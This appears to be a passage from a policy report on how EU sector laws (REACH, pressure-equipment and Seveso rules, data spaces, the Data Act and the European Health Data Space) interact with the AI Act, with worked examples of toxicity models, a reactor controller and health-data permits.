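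In the glossary of the draft annex, the inspectors repeat the AI Act's definition of AI word for word. The Commission had feared in 2021 that separate sectors would invent their own definitions.

### Computer predictions in place of tests under REACH

The more of a substance a company makes or imports, the more information it must submit under REACH. From 10 tonnes a year, this normally includes a test of how toxic the substance is to fish. The company should test on vertebrate animals only as a last resort, so it may be able to submit a computer prediction instead.

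Chemists call the usual models QSARs, short for quantitative structure–activity relationships. Such a model uses a substance's structure or simple properties to predict what it does. Annex XI of REACH, section 1.3, sets four conditions for using the result in place of a test:

- The model must be scientifically valid.
- The substance must fall within the model's applicability domain, the range of chemicals for which its predictions are reliable.
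- The result must be adequate for classifying the substance or assessing its risks.
- The company must document the method adequately.

Suppose a company wants to register a new solvent that has a molar mass of 150 grams per mole and does not react readily with other substances. Unreactive chemicals like this harm fish mainly by accumulating in their cell membranes, so their toxicity depends on how easily they move from water into fat. Chemists measure this by letting the substance divide between water and octanol, an oily alcohol. The solvent reaches a concentration 1,000 times higher in octanol than in water, so the logarithm of the ratio, log K<sub>ow</sub>, is 3.

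EU guidance on chemical risk assessment from 2003 gives a formula for unreactive substances:

log LC<sub>50</sub> = −0.85 × log K<sub>ow</sub> − 1.39

LC<sub>50</sub> is the concentration, in moles per litre, that kills half the fathead minnows in a tank within 96 hours. For the solvent, the right-hand side is −2.55 − 1.39 = −3.94, which gives an LC<sub>50</sub> of about 0.000115 moles per litre, or 17 milligrams per litre.

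Before using this figure, the company has to check the conditions. Chemists have tested the formula against many fish tests, so there is little doubt that it is valid. The solvent is inside the domain because it is unreactive. A similar molecule with an epoxide group, a small ring of atoms that reacts readily with proteins, would be outside it. The formula would predict about 17 milligrams for that molecule too, but the true figure could be a hundred times lower.

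Whether the result is adequate depends on its use. EU labelling law puts the solvent in a more severe hazard category if it breaks down slowly in the environment and its LC<sub>50</sub> is 10 milligrams per litre or less. The prediction of 17 is above that limit, but such formulas can easily be wrong by a factor of two. The company could choose the more severe category as a precaution or carry out a test. If the prediction had been 500 milligrams, an error of that size would not have affected the category.

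A formula with two constants would hardly count as AI, but a neural network trained on thousands of fish tests would. The network could also cover many more kinds of chemical, including some reactive ones. REACH sets the same four conditions for both. They are harder to apply to the network because its domain has no simple description, and the documentation is hard to complete if the supplier keeps its training data secret. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) principles that regulators use to judge validity also call for an explanation of the biological mechanism, but only "if possible", so the lack of one does not rule the network out.

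The domain condition resembles the requirement for representative data in Article 10 of the AI Act, but Article 10 concerns the system and its intended purpose. Under REACH, the company must show that the model is reliable for each substance it assesses. This is the better safeguard for a toxicity model, because a model that is excellent on average can still be badly wrong about one chemical. Pooling test results from many companies could widen the domain.

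A single formula can predict deaths among fish fairly well, but harm to an unborn child can arise in many ways, and ECHA seldom accepts predictions from models alone for such effects. The agency examines the content of only a share of registrations in detail. If it finds that a prediction does not meet the conditions, it can order the company to do the test, but by then the substance may have been on sale for years. Medicines law is stricter on this point, since nobody can sell a drug before a regulator has examined the evidence.

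### An AI controller in a chemical plant

AI that runs a chemical plant can injure people directly, and the AI Act may apply to it through product law. Suppose a plant makes ingredients for detergents by feeding ethylene oxide, a toxic and explosive gas, into a heated pressure vessel. The reaction releases heat, which speeds it up. If the cooling fails, the temperature and pressure can keep rising, in what engineers call a runaway, until the vessel bursts.

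The plant buys an AI controller that chooses the temperature that gives the most product, cuts off the gas if it predicts a runaway reaction, and shuts down the plant if sensors detect a gas leak.

Two laws in Annex I, Section A are relevant: the Pressure Equipment Directive (2014/68/EU) and the directive on equipment for explosive atmospheres (2014/34/EU, known as ATEX). In its draft guidelines, the European Commission gives an example of an AI safety component for each. For pressure equipment, the example is a system that predicts runaway pressure and triggers protective measures, and for ATEX equipment, it is a system meant to monitor gas concentrations and command a shutdown.

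The temperature function has no safety purpose, so its classification depends on what happens if it fails. The Commission discusses a similar case, AI that makes a household gas appliance burn more efficiently. Such AI is a safety component if the appliance's design means that a fault could cause an explosion, a fire or carbon monoxide. By the same reasoning, the temperature function is a safety component if the plant relies on the controller alone, because a bad choice of temperature could start a runaway reaction. It is not one if an independent switch always stops the gas before the vessel overheats, since a bad choice would then only waste material.

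A safety component is high-risk only if the sector law also requires an outside assessment of the product. The Pressure Equipment Directive sorts equipment into four categories by factors such as pressure, volume and the danger of the contents. The maker assesses equipment in the lowest category, while the other three require a notified body. A large vessel for ethylene oxide would be in one of those three. Devices that protect a vessel from excessive pressure are normally in the highest category, so a supplier that sells the runaway function as such a device will need a notified body too.

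Under ATEX, electrical equipment for places where explosive gas is often or occasionally present needs an outside assessment. The maker can do the assessment itself if the equipment is meant only for places where such gas is unlikely and would not last long. The same shutdown software could therefore be high-risk in equipment for one part of a plant and not in equipment for another. This distinction has some basis, because ignition is less likely where gas is rare, but the software could still fail to stop a leak there that poisons people.

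If the controller is high-risk, its provider must comply with Articles 9 to 15 from 2 August 2028, except where the Commission limits them under Article 2(13). Article 10 would be the hardest to meet. Real runaways are rare, so most training examples will come from simulations, and the provider would have to show that these examples represent this kind of reactor.

The position is less certain if the plant's own engineers write the software and connect it to a reactor that has been running for years. The Commission's draft covers AI supplied as an update, an add-on or a remote service, so the software need not be inside the vessel. But it must be a safety component of a regulated product, and a chemical plant as a whole is not a regulated product. The Pressure Equipment Directive does not treat an installation that a user assembles on its own site as a product for certification. The engineers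 could argue that their software belongs to the plant and not to the vessel, which passed its assessment long ago. A market surveillance authority might reply that the software acts as a protective device and needs the same assessment.

Annex III does not close this gap, because point 2 does not cover chemical plants. Software that protects a city's gas main is high-risk, but the engineers' system may not be, even though a burst vessel of ethylene oxide could also kill people outside the plant.

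### What the Seveso Directive adds

The EU's law on major industrial accidents, Directive 2012/18/EU, is known as Seveso III after the Italian town contaminated by dioxin from a chemical plant in 1976. It applies to sites that hold more than a set quantity of dangerous substances. For ethylene oxide, the lower threshold is 5 tonnes and the upper threshold is 50 tonnes.

Above 5 tonnes, the operator must notify the authorities, write a policy for preventing major accidents and carry it out through a safety management system. Above 50 tonnes, it must also prepare an emergency plan and submit a safety report showing that it has identified the possible accidents and taken the necessary measures. Before making a change that could significantly affect the danger of a major accident, it must review these documents and update them where necessary.

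Handing control of the gas feed to AI would normally be such a change. Under the Seveso Directive, the operator would have to consider what happens if the controller misreads a sensor, and whether the independent switch would still work. This applies whether or not the software came from a supplier or counts as a safety component, and whatever the vessel's category. Inspectors can examine the operator's assessment on site, and the authority must prohibit operation if the preventive measures are seriously deficient.

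This covers much of the gap for software that engineers write themselves. It is also better than the AI Act for plant safety in one way, because the operator must examine the AI together with the valves, alarms and staff around it. That matters because a reliable switch may make a mediocre model safer to use than an excellent model without one.

The Seveso Directive has no specific rules on training data, automatic logs or model accuracy. An inspector who knows reactors well may not think to ask whether the simulations included a partly blocked cooling pipe. A site with 4 tonnes of ethylene oxide and no other dangerous substances is below the directive's threshold, though general worker safety laws still apply. The NIS2 Directive covers cybersecurity at medium-sized and large chemical companies, but not ordinary model errors.

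### Whether existing law is enough

EFPIA considers the AI Act's limited role in medicines sensible. It argues that existing law already ensures that medicines are safe and effective, and that EMA's guidance adds oversight of AI. It also thinks that legislation struggles to keep up with the technology, and wants guidance that distinguishes uses by their stage of development, their effect on the assessment of a medicine and the degree of human control.

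This argument is persuasive for evidence that goes to a regulator. The kidney company cannot sell its tablet until it has convinced EMA, which can request the model and its training data. By contrast, a provider of high-risk recruitment software assesses its own product. The AI in a pivotal trial therefore receives closer outside scrutiny than much of the AI subject to the Act's full requirements.

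The argument is weaker for decisions that do not appear in the evidence. If a discovery model scores molecules too low when they would work best for people with less common genetic variants, the company never makes them, and EMA sees only the drug the company did develop. The agency asks companies to look for this kind of bias but has little opportunity to check. Adding medicines law to Annex I would not help, because a model used only for research would still be exempt.

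Guidance is also not always faster or clearer than legislation. Annex 22 is late, and in June 2026 EMA was still planning much of its other guidance. It expected to hold a workshop on AI in clinical development in early 2027 and a consultation on AI in monitoring side effects in the second quarter. The agency's data steering group also set up a coordination group that month to prevent gaps and contradictions between the documents, which suggests that inconsistency is a risk even within a single sector.

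The European Biotech Act, which the Commission proposed in December 2025, would make some of this work compulsory. Parliament and the Council were still negotiating it in June 2026. Article 31 would require EMA to develop guidance on AI for every stage of a medicine's life. EMA told industry that it would have to consult the Commission, including the AI Office, and agree the guidance with the Commission. The AI Office would then have a say in how drug companies use AI, although medicines law would remain outside Annex I.

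## Common European data spaces: shared rules and sector pools of data

A single factory or grid operator often lacks the representative data that Article 10 of the AI Act requires. The EU tries to address this problem in a similar way to how it regulates AI, with general laws for data in every sector and a common European data space that each sector builds for itself. The main difference is that a company must obey the AI Act but can usually choose whether to join a data space.

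### The 2020 data strategy

The European Commission published *A European strategy for data* in February 2020, on the same day as its White Paper on AI. The strategy proposed nine common data spaces, for manufacturing, the environment (the "Green Deal" space), mobility, health, finance, energy, agriculture, public administration and skills. The Commission chose fields where better use of data would affect a whole industry and the public, not just individual firms.

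The European Commission found that companies seldom shared data with each other. They feared losing a competitive advantage and did not trust partners to keep to a contract. When two firms generated data together, for instance with one firm's machine in the other's factory, it was often unclear who could use the data. Small firms also had little bargaining power.

Even so, the Commission decided against detailed rules for all sectors at the outset. It thought nobody yet understood the data economy well enough to write them, and preferred to experiment and adjust. Discussions were also further along in some sectors than in others, and more public interest was at stake in health than in manufacturing. The general framework would therefore deal mainly with governance and technical compatibility. The Commission would support a right to obtain another company's data only in particular sectors,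 and only where competition law could not correct a market failure.

Fourteen months later, the Commission proposed detailed horizontal rules for high-risk AI. The two decisions conflict less than they seem to, because a faulty AI system can injure someone, whereas too little data sharing mostly means a lost opportunity. But the Commission departed from its principle on access rights in 2022, when it proposed the Data Act, which gives users of connected products in every sector a right to the data those products generate.

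### Fourteen spaces, few in routine use

The EU has since added spaces for cultural heritage, language, media, research and tourism, bringing the total to 14, and it plans another for defence. According to the European Commission's *Data Union Strategy* (2025), the EU invested €336 million in the 14 spaces between 2021 and 2024, an average of €24 million each. In 2020 the Commission had hoped for €4–6 billion from all sources, including about €2 billion from the EU, but that money was also meant to pay for cloud infrastructure.

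Most of the 14 common European data spaces are probably not yet in routine use. The European Commission's *Common European Data Spaces* (2024) reported that some were still in preparation and others were being rolled out. How many are operating depends on whether a roll-out counts, since it can begin years before companies exchange data regularly. The cultural heritage space had a head start because it builds on Europeana, an existing online collection. Soldavini, in *The Single Data Market*, an article for the Italian newspaper Il Sole 24 Ore, reports that the Commission aims to make at least four spaces, those for health, mobility, energy and public administration, operational in 2026–2027. *Common European data spaces*, on the EU's open data portal data.europa.eu, still describes many of the spaces as evolving.

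### How a data space works

A data space is usually a network, not a central database. The details vary, but a typical exchange goes like this:

1. A governing body, such as an industry association or a public authority, writes the rulebook. It decides who may join, which technical standards they use and what happens if someone breaks the rules.
2. A company applies to join. The governing body, or a service it trusts, checks the company's identity and issues a digital credential.
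3. A data holder describes a dataset in the catalogue, including its format and terms of use. The data stay on the holder's own computers.
4. Another participant finds the entry and asks for access. Each side runs a program called a connector, and the two connectors check the credentials and agree on terms, such as "for research only" or "delete after one year".
5. The holder's connector sends the data directly to the user. Alternatively, the user sends its analysis program to the holder and receives only the results.

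The holder's control is strongest in the second version of step 5. A connector can block a request, but once another company has a copy of the data, the software can do little to stop misuse. The holder then has to rely on the contract and the courts.

Many newcomers still have to operate their own connectors, which also slows adoption, according to Tiran in *Data Space Brief #7*, a newsletter of the International Data Spaces Association. The association promotes data spaces, so it has no reason to exaggerate the difficulty.

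To support the data spaces, the European Commission commissioned Simpl, open-source software meant to give them a common technical base. It also funds the Data Spaces Support Centre, which publishes a blueprint and a glossary. Fraunhofer ISST's *Data Spaces Support Centre* describes the centre's test of how mature a data space is, which covers governance, business, law, interoperability, control over data, and trust. CEN and CENELEC now maintain the test as a technical specification.

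### The Data Governance Act and the Data Act

Two general laws support the spaces. The Data Governance Act, which has applied since September 2023, is meant to make data sharing more trustworthy. It regulates data intermediaries, companies that connect data holders with users. An intermediary must be neutral, so it can't use the data passing through its service to build a competing business. The Act also sets conditions for reusing sensitive data held by public bodies and lets people and companies donate data through recognised organisations. Its European Data Innovation Board, which includes national authorities, advises the Commission on matters common to all the spaces.

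The Data Act has applied since September 2025 and can increase the supply of data. A factory that owns a connected robot can obtain the data the robot generates and have the manufacturer send them to a repair company. The manufacturer can insist on measures to keep its trade secrets confidential, and in exceptional cases it can refuse to share the data if disclosure is highly likely to cause it serious economic damage. The Act also protects companies against unfair data-sharing terms imposed by a stronger partner.

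Article 33 of the Data Act sets the interoperability requirements for data spaces. A participant that offers data must describe their content, the restrictions on use, how it collected them, and their quality and uncertainty. It must also publish available information on formats and vocabularies, and explain the technical means of access well enough for others to retrieve the data automatically.

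Like product law, Article 33 leaves the technical detail to harmonised standards. In July 2025 the Commission asked the European standards bodies for standards to support these rules. The data spaces therefore depend on standards being written, and late standards helped to delay the AI Act.

Article 33 makes data easier to understand but not necessarily easier to combine. One company may record a fault as "bearing failure" and another as "code 17". Both can comply if they explain their terms, but the user still has to translate between them.

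A company can also have duties under both the AI Act and the Data Act for the same product. A lift maker with high-risk AI must check its training data under the AI Act and share the lift's data with the building owner under the Data Act. In *Interplay between the AI Act and the EU digital legislative framework*, a study for the European Parliament, Graux, Garstka and colleagues (2025) consider many such duties reasonable on their own but find the combined burden significant, especially for small firms. They recommend that the authorities first issue joint guidance, and that the laws be consolidated in the long term.

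### The 2025 proposal to merge the data laws

The Commission has already proposed some consolidation. In November 2025, alongside the Digital Omnibus on AI, it presented a separate omnibus on data, privacy and incident reporting. This would repeal the Data Governance Act, which had applied for only two years, and move its main provisions into the Data Act. The rules for data intermediaries would become lighter and voluntary, because the Commission now thinks the current ones limit the growth of a young industry.

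The proposal would also change data protection law in ways that would affect the data spaces. It would confirm that a company can train AI on personal data on the basis of its "legitimate interest", without asking for consent. Many companies already rely on this basis, but its legality is disputed.

The AI omnibus became law in July 2026, but the data omnibus is still at an early stage. The member states agreed their position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026), with Germany, Austria and Estonia voting against it (Rudl, *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, 2026). The Council kept the legitimate-interest rule and people's right to object. It rejected a narrower definition of personal data, which would have taken some pseudonymised data (data with names replaced by codes) outside data protection law. Instead, it proposed guidance on pseudonymisation.

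*Daten-Omnibus* (KIberblick, 2026) reports that Parliament expects to adopt its position in February 2027 and that negotiations with the Council can start only then. These negotiations may be difficult. *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co* (Stroebele Romero, 2026) reports that Parliament's political camps were still far apart in October. Both data laws continue to apply until the two institutions agree.

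### Training data and the new data labs

Under Recital 68 of the AI Act, the data spaces are expected to help developers obtain high-quality data for training, validating and testing AI. But a recital creates no right to data. A provider of high-risk AI that cannot find representative data must still comply with Article 10, even if the relevant space is years from completion.

A working data space could make it easier to comply with Article 10 of the AI Act, which requires the provider to document where its data came from, how it prepared them and what gaps remain. The descriptions required by Article 33 of the Data Act would provide some of this information, but would not establish whether the data suit the new system. For example, even perfectly documented readings from wind turbines on land may be a poor basis for predicting faults at sea, where salt damages the equipment.

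The Commission made AI the main purpose of its data policy in the Data Union Strategy of November 2025. It cited research suggesting that developers could run out of public training data between 2026 and 2032, and it wanted to open up data that companies and public bodies keep to themselves. It planned to invest about €100 million more in the data spaces from 2026. Future EU funding would favour fields of public interest, such as health and energy, while manufacturing and finance would have to rely more on the market.

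The strategy's main new instrument is the data lab, a service centre that connects the data spaces with AI developers. The first labs belong to the AI Factories, EU-supported centres that give companies access to supercomputers. A lab helps companies find, clean, label and pseudonymise data. It can also generate synthetic data, artificial records with the same statistical patterns as real ones.

The European Commission gives the example of a company that wants to predict faults in electric cars. It needs sensor data from several carmakers, which hesitate to share it because of trade secrets, privacy and competition law. With a lab's help, the company could use federated learning, in which each carmaker trains a copy of a shared model on its own computers and sends back only the changes. The lab combines the changes and repeats the process until the model stops improving.

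This protects the carmakers' data, but it can make Article 10 harder to satisfy if the system is high-risk. Because the developer can't look at the raw data, it may not notice if one carmaker has left out every car repaired by an independent garage. The carmakers or the lab would have to run the checks and report the results in enough detail for the developer's technical file. As the provider, the developer would still be responsible under the AI Act.

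### Energy and car manufacturing compared

The energy data space is a public project with three priorities: helping customers shift their electricity use, charging electric cars at suitable times, and planning building renovations. Catena-X, a data space for the car industry, started in 2021 as a German industry project with members such as BMW, Mercedes-Benz and SAP. The EU also funds its own manufacturing projects, but Catena-X is the best-known data space that an industry has built for itself.

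| | Energy data space | Catena-X |
|---|---|---|
| Membership | Project partners so far; intended for grid operators, suppliers and service companies | An association of well over 100 carmakers, suppliers and software companies |
| Data shared | Electricity use, car charging and building data | Origin of parts, carbon footprints, quality problems and production capacity |
| Funding | EU research and digital programmes | Roughly €100 million of German public money at the start, plus industry contributions and fees |
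| Evidence of use | Pilot projects; EU support for a first operational version runs from 2024 to 2027 | Commercial services since 2023 |

Catena-X is ahead of the energy space, but the last row does not measure how much data either space moves. The European Commission listed six research projects and several milestones in its 2024 account of the energy space, but gave no figures for datasets exchanged or models trained. Catena-X's membership is also a poor guide to data exchange, since a company can join and share very little.

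The car industry has a stronger reason to share data. A carmaker needs information from its suppliers to calculate a car's carbon footprint, and EU law will require a digital passport for electric-car batteries. A carmaker can also make data sharing a condition of a purchase contract, while no grid operator has comparable power over the others. A small supplier may find it hard to refuse, even if participation is formally voluntary.

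Despite its success, Catena-X may not provide much training data. A certificate of where a battery's cobalt came from helps a carmaker comply with the law, but it contains little that would help a model learn why batteries fail. Catena-X's data on product quality are more promising. *Data Space Brief #6* (Tiran, 2026) reports that Catena-X now standardises how digital twins, virtual copies of physical products, describe data across companies. This could save developers some of the work of translating each supplier's records.

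### A small firm looking for smart-meter data

A firm with ten employees wants to predict faults in the cables that connect homes to the electricity network. A damaged connection can make the voltage in a house fluctuate for weeks before it fails, and some smart meters record this. To train a model, the firm needs voltage readings from many homes and a record of which connections later failed.

The firm could first seek the data from households. EU rules adopted in June 2023 standardise how customers obtain their electricity data and pass them to a company of their choice. These rules cover metering and consumption data, so the firm might not receive the voltage readings, and it would not receive the network operator's repair records. It would also see few cases of the fault. If one connection in 1,000 develops the fault each year, an operator with 200,000 connections has 200 cases a year.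 If 5% of its customers agree to share their data, the firm will see only about ten of them.

The Data Act can help with other equipment. If the operator has bought connected sensors for its transformers, it is their user under the Act and can have the manufacturer send the sensor data to the firm. The firm may use the data to train its fault predictor, but not to develop a competing sensor. This route also depends on the operator's cooperation, and it does not cover the repair records.

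The firm therefore needs several operators to share data voluntarily. Collecting 1,000 faults from one operator of this size would take five years, whereas five such operators would have that many from a single year.

In a finished energy space, the firm would search the catalogue for voltage readings with matching repair records. It would prove its identity and agree not to pass on the data, and perhaps to pay a fee. Each operator would also need a lawful basis for sharing, because a household's readings can reveal when people are at home. The operator could replace addresses with codes, but the readings would normally still be personal data for the operator, which holds the key. A data lab could avoid most of the data transfer by arranging federated training.

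The firm would then have to make the records comparable. One operator may store readings every 15 minutes and another only daily averages, which can hide the fluctuations. An operator may also count every repair as a fault, including repairs to cables cut by builders, which no voltage pattern could have predicted. If the firm missed this, it would train its model on false examples.

Finally, the firm would have to ask whether an operator will use the predictions in place of regular inspections, because this could make the system high-risk under the AI Act. If the system is high-risk, the firm would need Article 10 documentation from all five operators. The data contracts should require this documentation from the start, since an operator has little reason to reconstruct old records later.

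For now, the firm will probably have to negotiate with the operators one by one. Its most persuasive offer is the finished product. An operator that contributes data could receive the predictor at a discount and would benefit from other networks' fault records. The 2020 strategy described this kind of return, listing access to other contributors' data, analytical results and services as rewards for sharing.

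### The common data platform on chemicals

In chemicals policy, by contrast, a regulation adopted in late 2025 gives ECHA, the EU chemicals agency, about three years to build a common platform for chemicals data held by EU bodies, including the food safety, medicines and environment agencies. Companies have already had to submit much of this information under REACH, pesticide law and other rules, so nobody has to persuade them to contribute. The agencies also have no competitive advantage to lose by sharing it.

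The platform could help developers of toxicity models. Fish tests in a pesticide file and a REACH registration may cover similar molecules, and a model trained on both could make reliable predictions for a wider range of chemicals. The regulation also requires companies to notify authorities of certain safety studies when they commission them, which makes it harder to leave an unfavourable result out of a file. This also helps models, which learn little about harm from data that show mostly harmless substances.

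But confidential information on the platform stays protected under the law that required it, so authorities will see more than outside developers. Existing data are also limited for substances made in small quantities, and collecting the files in one place doesn't fill that gap.

### Weak incentives and overlapping bodies

Soldavini finds that in one sector after another, the rules exist but the infrastructure is young and companies have little reason to take part. Established energy companies are reluctant to share information they consider strategic, and farmers distrust technology platforms. It is also unclear who should pay for a space once public funding ends. Data holders pay to prepare their data, while much of the benefit goes to whoever builds products with it.

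Defenders of the spaces expected them to encourage companies to share data by making sharing cheaper. Eckhardt, in *EU Data Strategy*, an analysis for the think tank cep, argued that the spaces could lower transaction costs and produce common standards and contract templates. This helps companies that want to share data but find each contract too expensive, although it does little for those that expect a rival to profit from their data.

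In *A European strategy for data*, the employers' federation BusinessEurope supports the spaces on the basis that sharing between companies stays voluntary and is encouraged with incentives. Compulsion has drawbacks, since a company that must hand over its data may collect less of it or describe it badly. But the Commission identified weak incentives as a problem in 2020, and in 2025 it still found much valuable data locked away or underused.

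Trade secrets are a more specific obstacle to data sharing. The European Commission lists uncertainty about them among the remaining weaknesses of the data laws, and it promises guidance and offers methods such as federated learning. These methods reduce the risk of exposing secrets but don't remove it, because outsiders can sometimes infer facts about the training data from a model's behaviour. A manufacturer with valuable process data may therefore still refuse to share it.

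Critics also object to the number of bodies. In energy alone, the Commission's 2024 paper mentions an expert group with a subgroup on data, a technology platform and an initiative called Bridge, in addition to the Support Centre and the Data Innovation Board. Data labs have since joined them. The Commission answers that the Support Centre exists to keep the spaces compatible and that the Board will remain the central forum. Each body has a plausible task, but a firm with ten employees cannot follow them all. Tiran (2026) reports in *Data Space Brief #10* that the Support Centre's second phase concentrates on spaces that small companies can actually join.

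Germany presented Gaia-X, a project for a European network of cloud services, in 2019, and many expected it to become the technical basis of the data spaces. According to Soldavini, it produced specifications and pilot projects but no infrastructure able to compete with American cloud companies. Critics blamed its complicated governance and its members' conflicting interests, problems that could also affect the data spaces. Gaia-X now concentrates on standards, and the data spaces still need cloud providers.

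The claim that the spaces already provide much training data is the hardest to support. In its strategy, the Commission mostly counts available data rather than data developers have used. For language, it reports 477 billion tokens (words or parts of words) and calls this comparable to leading training datasets. Meta trained its Llama 3 models on about 15 trillion tokens in 2024, roughly thirty times as many.

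The comparison is somewhat unfair to the data spaces, because size matters less for specialised systems. A thousand well-documented cable faults would be more useful to the small energy firm than any amount of text. Texts in smaller European languages can also be valuable because they are scarce. The Data Act has applied only since September 2025, so its effects have had little time to appear. But the EU has funded some of the spaces since 2022, so it could reasonably publish by now how many outside developers have obtained data from each one and what they built with it.

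Data sharing has gone furthest mostly where someone had the power to require it. Carmakers can require it in their purchase contracts, and chemicals law obliges companies to submit test results. The EU law that set up the health space also obliges hospitals and other holders to make data available, but the energy space has no equivalent requirement for the network data that the small firm needs.

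## The European Health Data Space: a data space set up by law

The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2025/327* (2025) sets up the European Health Data Space (EHDS) and obliges most organisations that hold health data to make them available for approved purposes, including training AI. This duty starts in March 2029 for most kinds of data. The European Patients' Forum (EPF, 2025) describes the EHDS as the first of the nine sector data spaces planned in the EU's 2020 data strategy.

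### Primary and secondary use

Primary use means using a patient's health data to care for that patient. Patients will be able to see important parts of their records online, immediately and free of charge, and doctors in other member states will be able to obtain those parts through the MyHealth@EU network. According to the European Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions on the European Health Data Space* (2026), this starts on 26 March 2029 for patient summaries, electronic prescriptions and records of dispensed medicines, and two years later for medical images, test results and discharge reports.

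The Commission is now setting the technical rules. *EU sets digital ID rules for cross-border health data exchange* (Macdonald, 2026) reports that patients and doctors will identify themselves through the EU's digital identity system. *Un paso más hacia la historia clínica única* (Redacción Médica, 2026) reports that in November the Commission took a further step towards letting people download their medical information in a standard form.

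Secondary use covers other purposes, such as research, official statistics and product development. Suppose the company that makes the X-ray software for collapsed lungs wants to train a new version on images from hospitals in five countries. It must apply to a health data access body, a public authority that each member state has to designate, because it has no right to demand the images from a hospital directly. If that body approves, the hospital must supply them.

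The date depends on the kind of data:

- From 26 March 2029, holders must share health records, data from medical devices and wellness apps, reimbursement claims, disease registries and biobank data.
- From 26 March 2031, they must also share genetic and other molecular data, data from completed clinical trials and device studies, research surveys, and data on influences such as income and behaviour.

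X-ray images are part of health records, so the company can apply from 2029, but the common European format for exchanging images becomes compulsory only in 2031. Most hospitals already store X-rays in an international format, but the radiologists' reports may be harder to combine.

### Finding the images

Hospitals must describe their datasets to the access body and check the descriptions every year. The access body publishes the descriptions in a national catalogue, and the Commission will link the national catalogues. The Commission's draft rules of April 2026 require a common format for the descriptions, according to Digital Policy Alert (2026).

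A dataset may also have a quality label, which is compulsory if public money paid for collecting the data. The label covers matters such as completeness, accuracy, checks for bias and how well the data represent the population. A hospital still has to offer poor data, but with a low rating. The label therefore helps the company choose a dataset, but doesn't guarantee that the images are good enough.

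The company can also ask the access body for statistics without seeing any patient's data. For example, it could ask how many X-rays show a collapsed lung before treatment, broken down by age and type of machine. The answer may take six months, but it could save the company from applying for access to a large archive with only 40 useful cases.

### Applying for a permit

One application covers all five countries. The company must explain what it wants to do, who will benefit, which data it needs and for how long, and how it will prevent misuse. It must also name the people who will work with the data.

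The European Parliament and Council explicitly included training, testing and evaluating algorithms among the permitted purposes. They treat this as scientific research, which must contribute to public health or to the quality and safety of care, and aim to benefit patients or health professionals. Companies can qualify as easily as universities. Teaching and improving treatment are also permitted, but only public bodies may use the data for policymaking, official statistics and public health protection.

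Nobody may use the data to advertise, to develop harmful products such as tobacco or weapons, or to make decisions that harm people, such as refusing them a job or raising their insurance premiums. The ban on harmful decisions covers groups as well as individuals, so an insurer could not use the X-rays to set higher premiums for a district with many lung patients.

The access body must provide anonymised data, from which nobody can identify a patient, if these are sufficient. Otherwise it can provide pseudonymised data, in which codes replace patients' names. The X-ray company has a good argument for pseudonymised data, because the codes show which images belong to the same patient. All of a patient's X-rays should be in either the training data or the test data. Otherwise the model may recognise the patient's ribs and do better in the test than it would on new patients.

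Each of the five access bodies decides on its own country's data, so two may give the company a permit while the other three refuse. A body may recognise another's permit but does not have to. The time limits are as follows.

| Step | Normal limit | With extension |
|---|---|---|
| Access body decides on a complete application | 3 months | 6 months |
| Hospital delivers the images to the access body | 3 months | 6 months |
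| Access body prepares the images and opens access | 2 months | Longer if the body says so |
| Total | 8 months | 14 months or more |

If the company applies on the first possible day, it should have the images by late November 2029, almost 16 months after the AI Act's high-risk rules begin to apply to medical devices. Until then, a developer will have to obtain representative training data by other means, such as contracts with hospitals.

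Member states can designate hospitals with suitable expertise and computers as trusted data holders. Such a hospital assesses the application and sends the access body a recommendation. This is officially a simplified procedure, but it can take four months, two for the assessment and two for the decision, which is a month more than the normal limit. It may still save time later, because the trusted hospital gives the company access directly.

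Access bodies may charge for assessing the application and preparing the data, and can pass on the hospital's costs. Fees must be in proportion to these costs. Member states can offer discounts to public bodies, university researchers and companies with fewer than ten employees. The access body must give an estimate before issuing a permit, and a company that finds it too high can withdraw and pay only for work already done.

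### The secure processing environment

The company's named staff use the patients' data by logging in to a secure processing environment, a protected computer system that records what they do. The company never receives the patients' data on its own computers. Staff can bring in their own data and software but can take out only non-personal data, and the access body must review what they want to download.

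If national contact points ask, the Commission can provide one environment for data from several countries. Otherwise the company may have to use five separate environments. It could still train a shared model using federated learning, but the access bodies would have to check the model updates that leave each environment.

If the company makes a significant finding about a patient, such as a tumour that the radiologist missed, it must report it to the access body, which informs the hospital. The hospital then tells the patient or the doctor under national law, unless the patient has asked not to know.

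A permit lasts up to ten years, and the access body can extend it once by up to ten more. The data in the secure environment must be deleted within six months of the permit expiring. Deletion could cause difficulties under the AI Act, which lets a notified body examine the training data where necessary. Only people named in the permit can enter the environment, so the company should plan for the notified body's access when it applies for the permit. It can also ask the access body to keep the formula that produced the dataset, but a dataset rebuilt years later under a new permit would lack data from patients who had opted out in the meantime.

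### Whether a trained model may leave

The images have to stay in the secure environment, but a model that could not leave would be useless as a product. The regulation has no explicit rule on whether a trained model may leave. It requires the access body to ensure that users download only non-personal data, and requires published results to be anonymous. The best reading is that a model may leave if nobody can obtain patients' data from it.

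In December 2024, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, concluded that a model trained on personal data is anonymous only if the chance of extracting personal data from it, or of obtaining them by querying it, is insignificant. This has to be judged case by case.

Some models, such as nearest-neighbour programs, plainly fail this test. They classify a new X-ray by comparing it with stored training images, so taking out the program would mean taking out the images. A neural network stores only numbers adjusted during training, but those numbers can preserve details of unusual images. An attacker may also be able to work out whether a particular patient's X-ray was in the training data.

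The company could test its model with such attacks before asking to download it. To protect privacy, it could also add random noise during training, which limits how much the model learns from any one patient. However, this usually makes the model less accurate, often especially for small groups of patients, which could make it harder to meet the AI Act's requirements on accuracy and bias.

The decision matters to the company because a user that extracts personal health data from a secure environment risks a fine of up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover. Yet the company may have to spend years on a model without knowing what evidence the access body will accept. Five access bodies could also each apply a different test. It would help the company to agree on the test when it applies for the permit.

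It must also publish its "results or output" within 18 months of finishing its work in the environment. The regulation does not define these words, but a report on the model's accuracy would probably be enough, since a duty to publish the model itself would remove much of the incentive to develop it.

### The right to opt out

Patients can opt out of secondary use at any time without giving a reason, and can change their minds later. Each member state must provide a simple way to do this. The European Parliament and Council set three limits on the right to opt out.

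An opt-out affects only permits issued after it. If a patient opts out the day after the X-ray company gets a ten-year permit, the company can still use that patient's images until the permit ends. The right also does not apply if nobody can identify the patient in the dataset. If a research institute holds only coded images and no longer needs to know whose they are, it does not have to collect names just to honour opt-outs.

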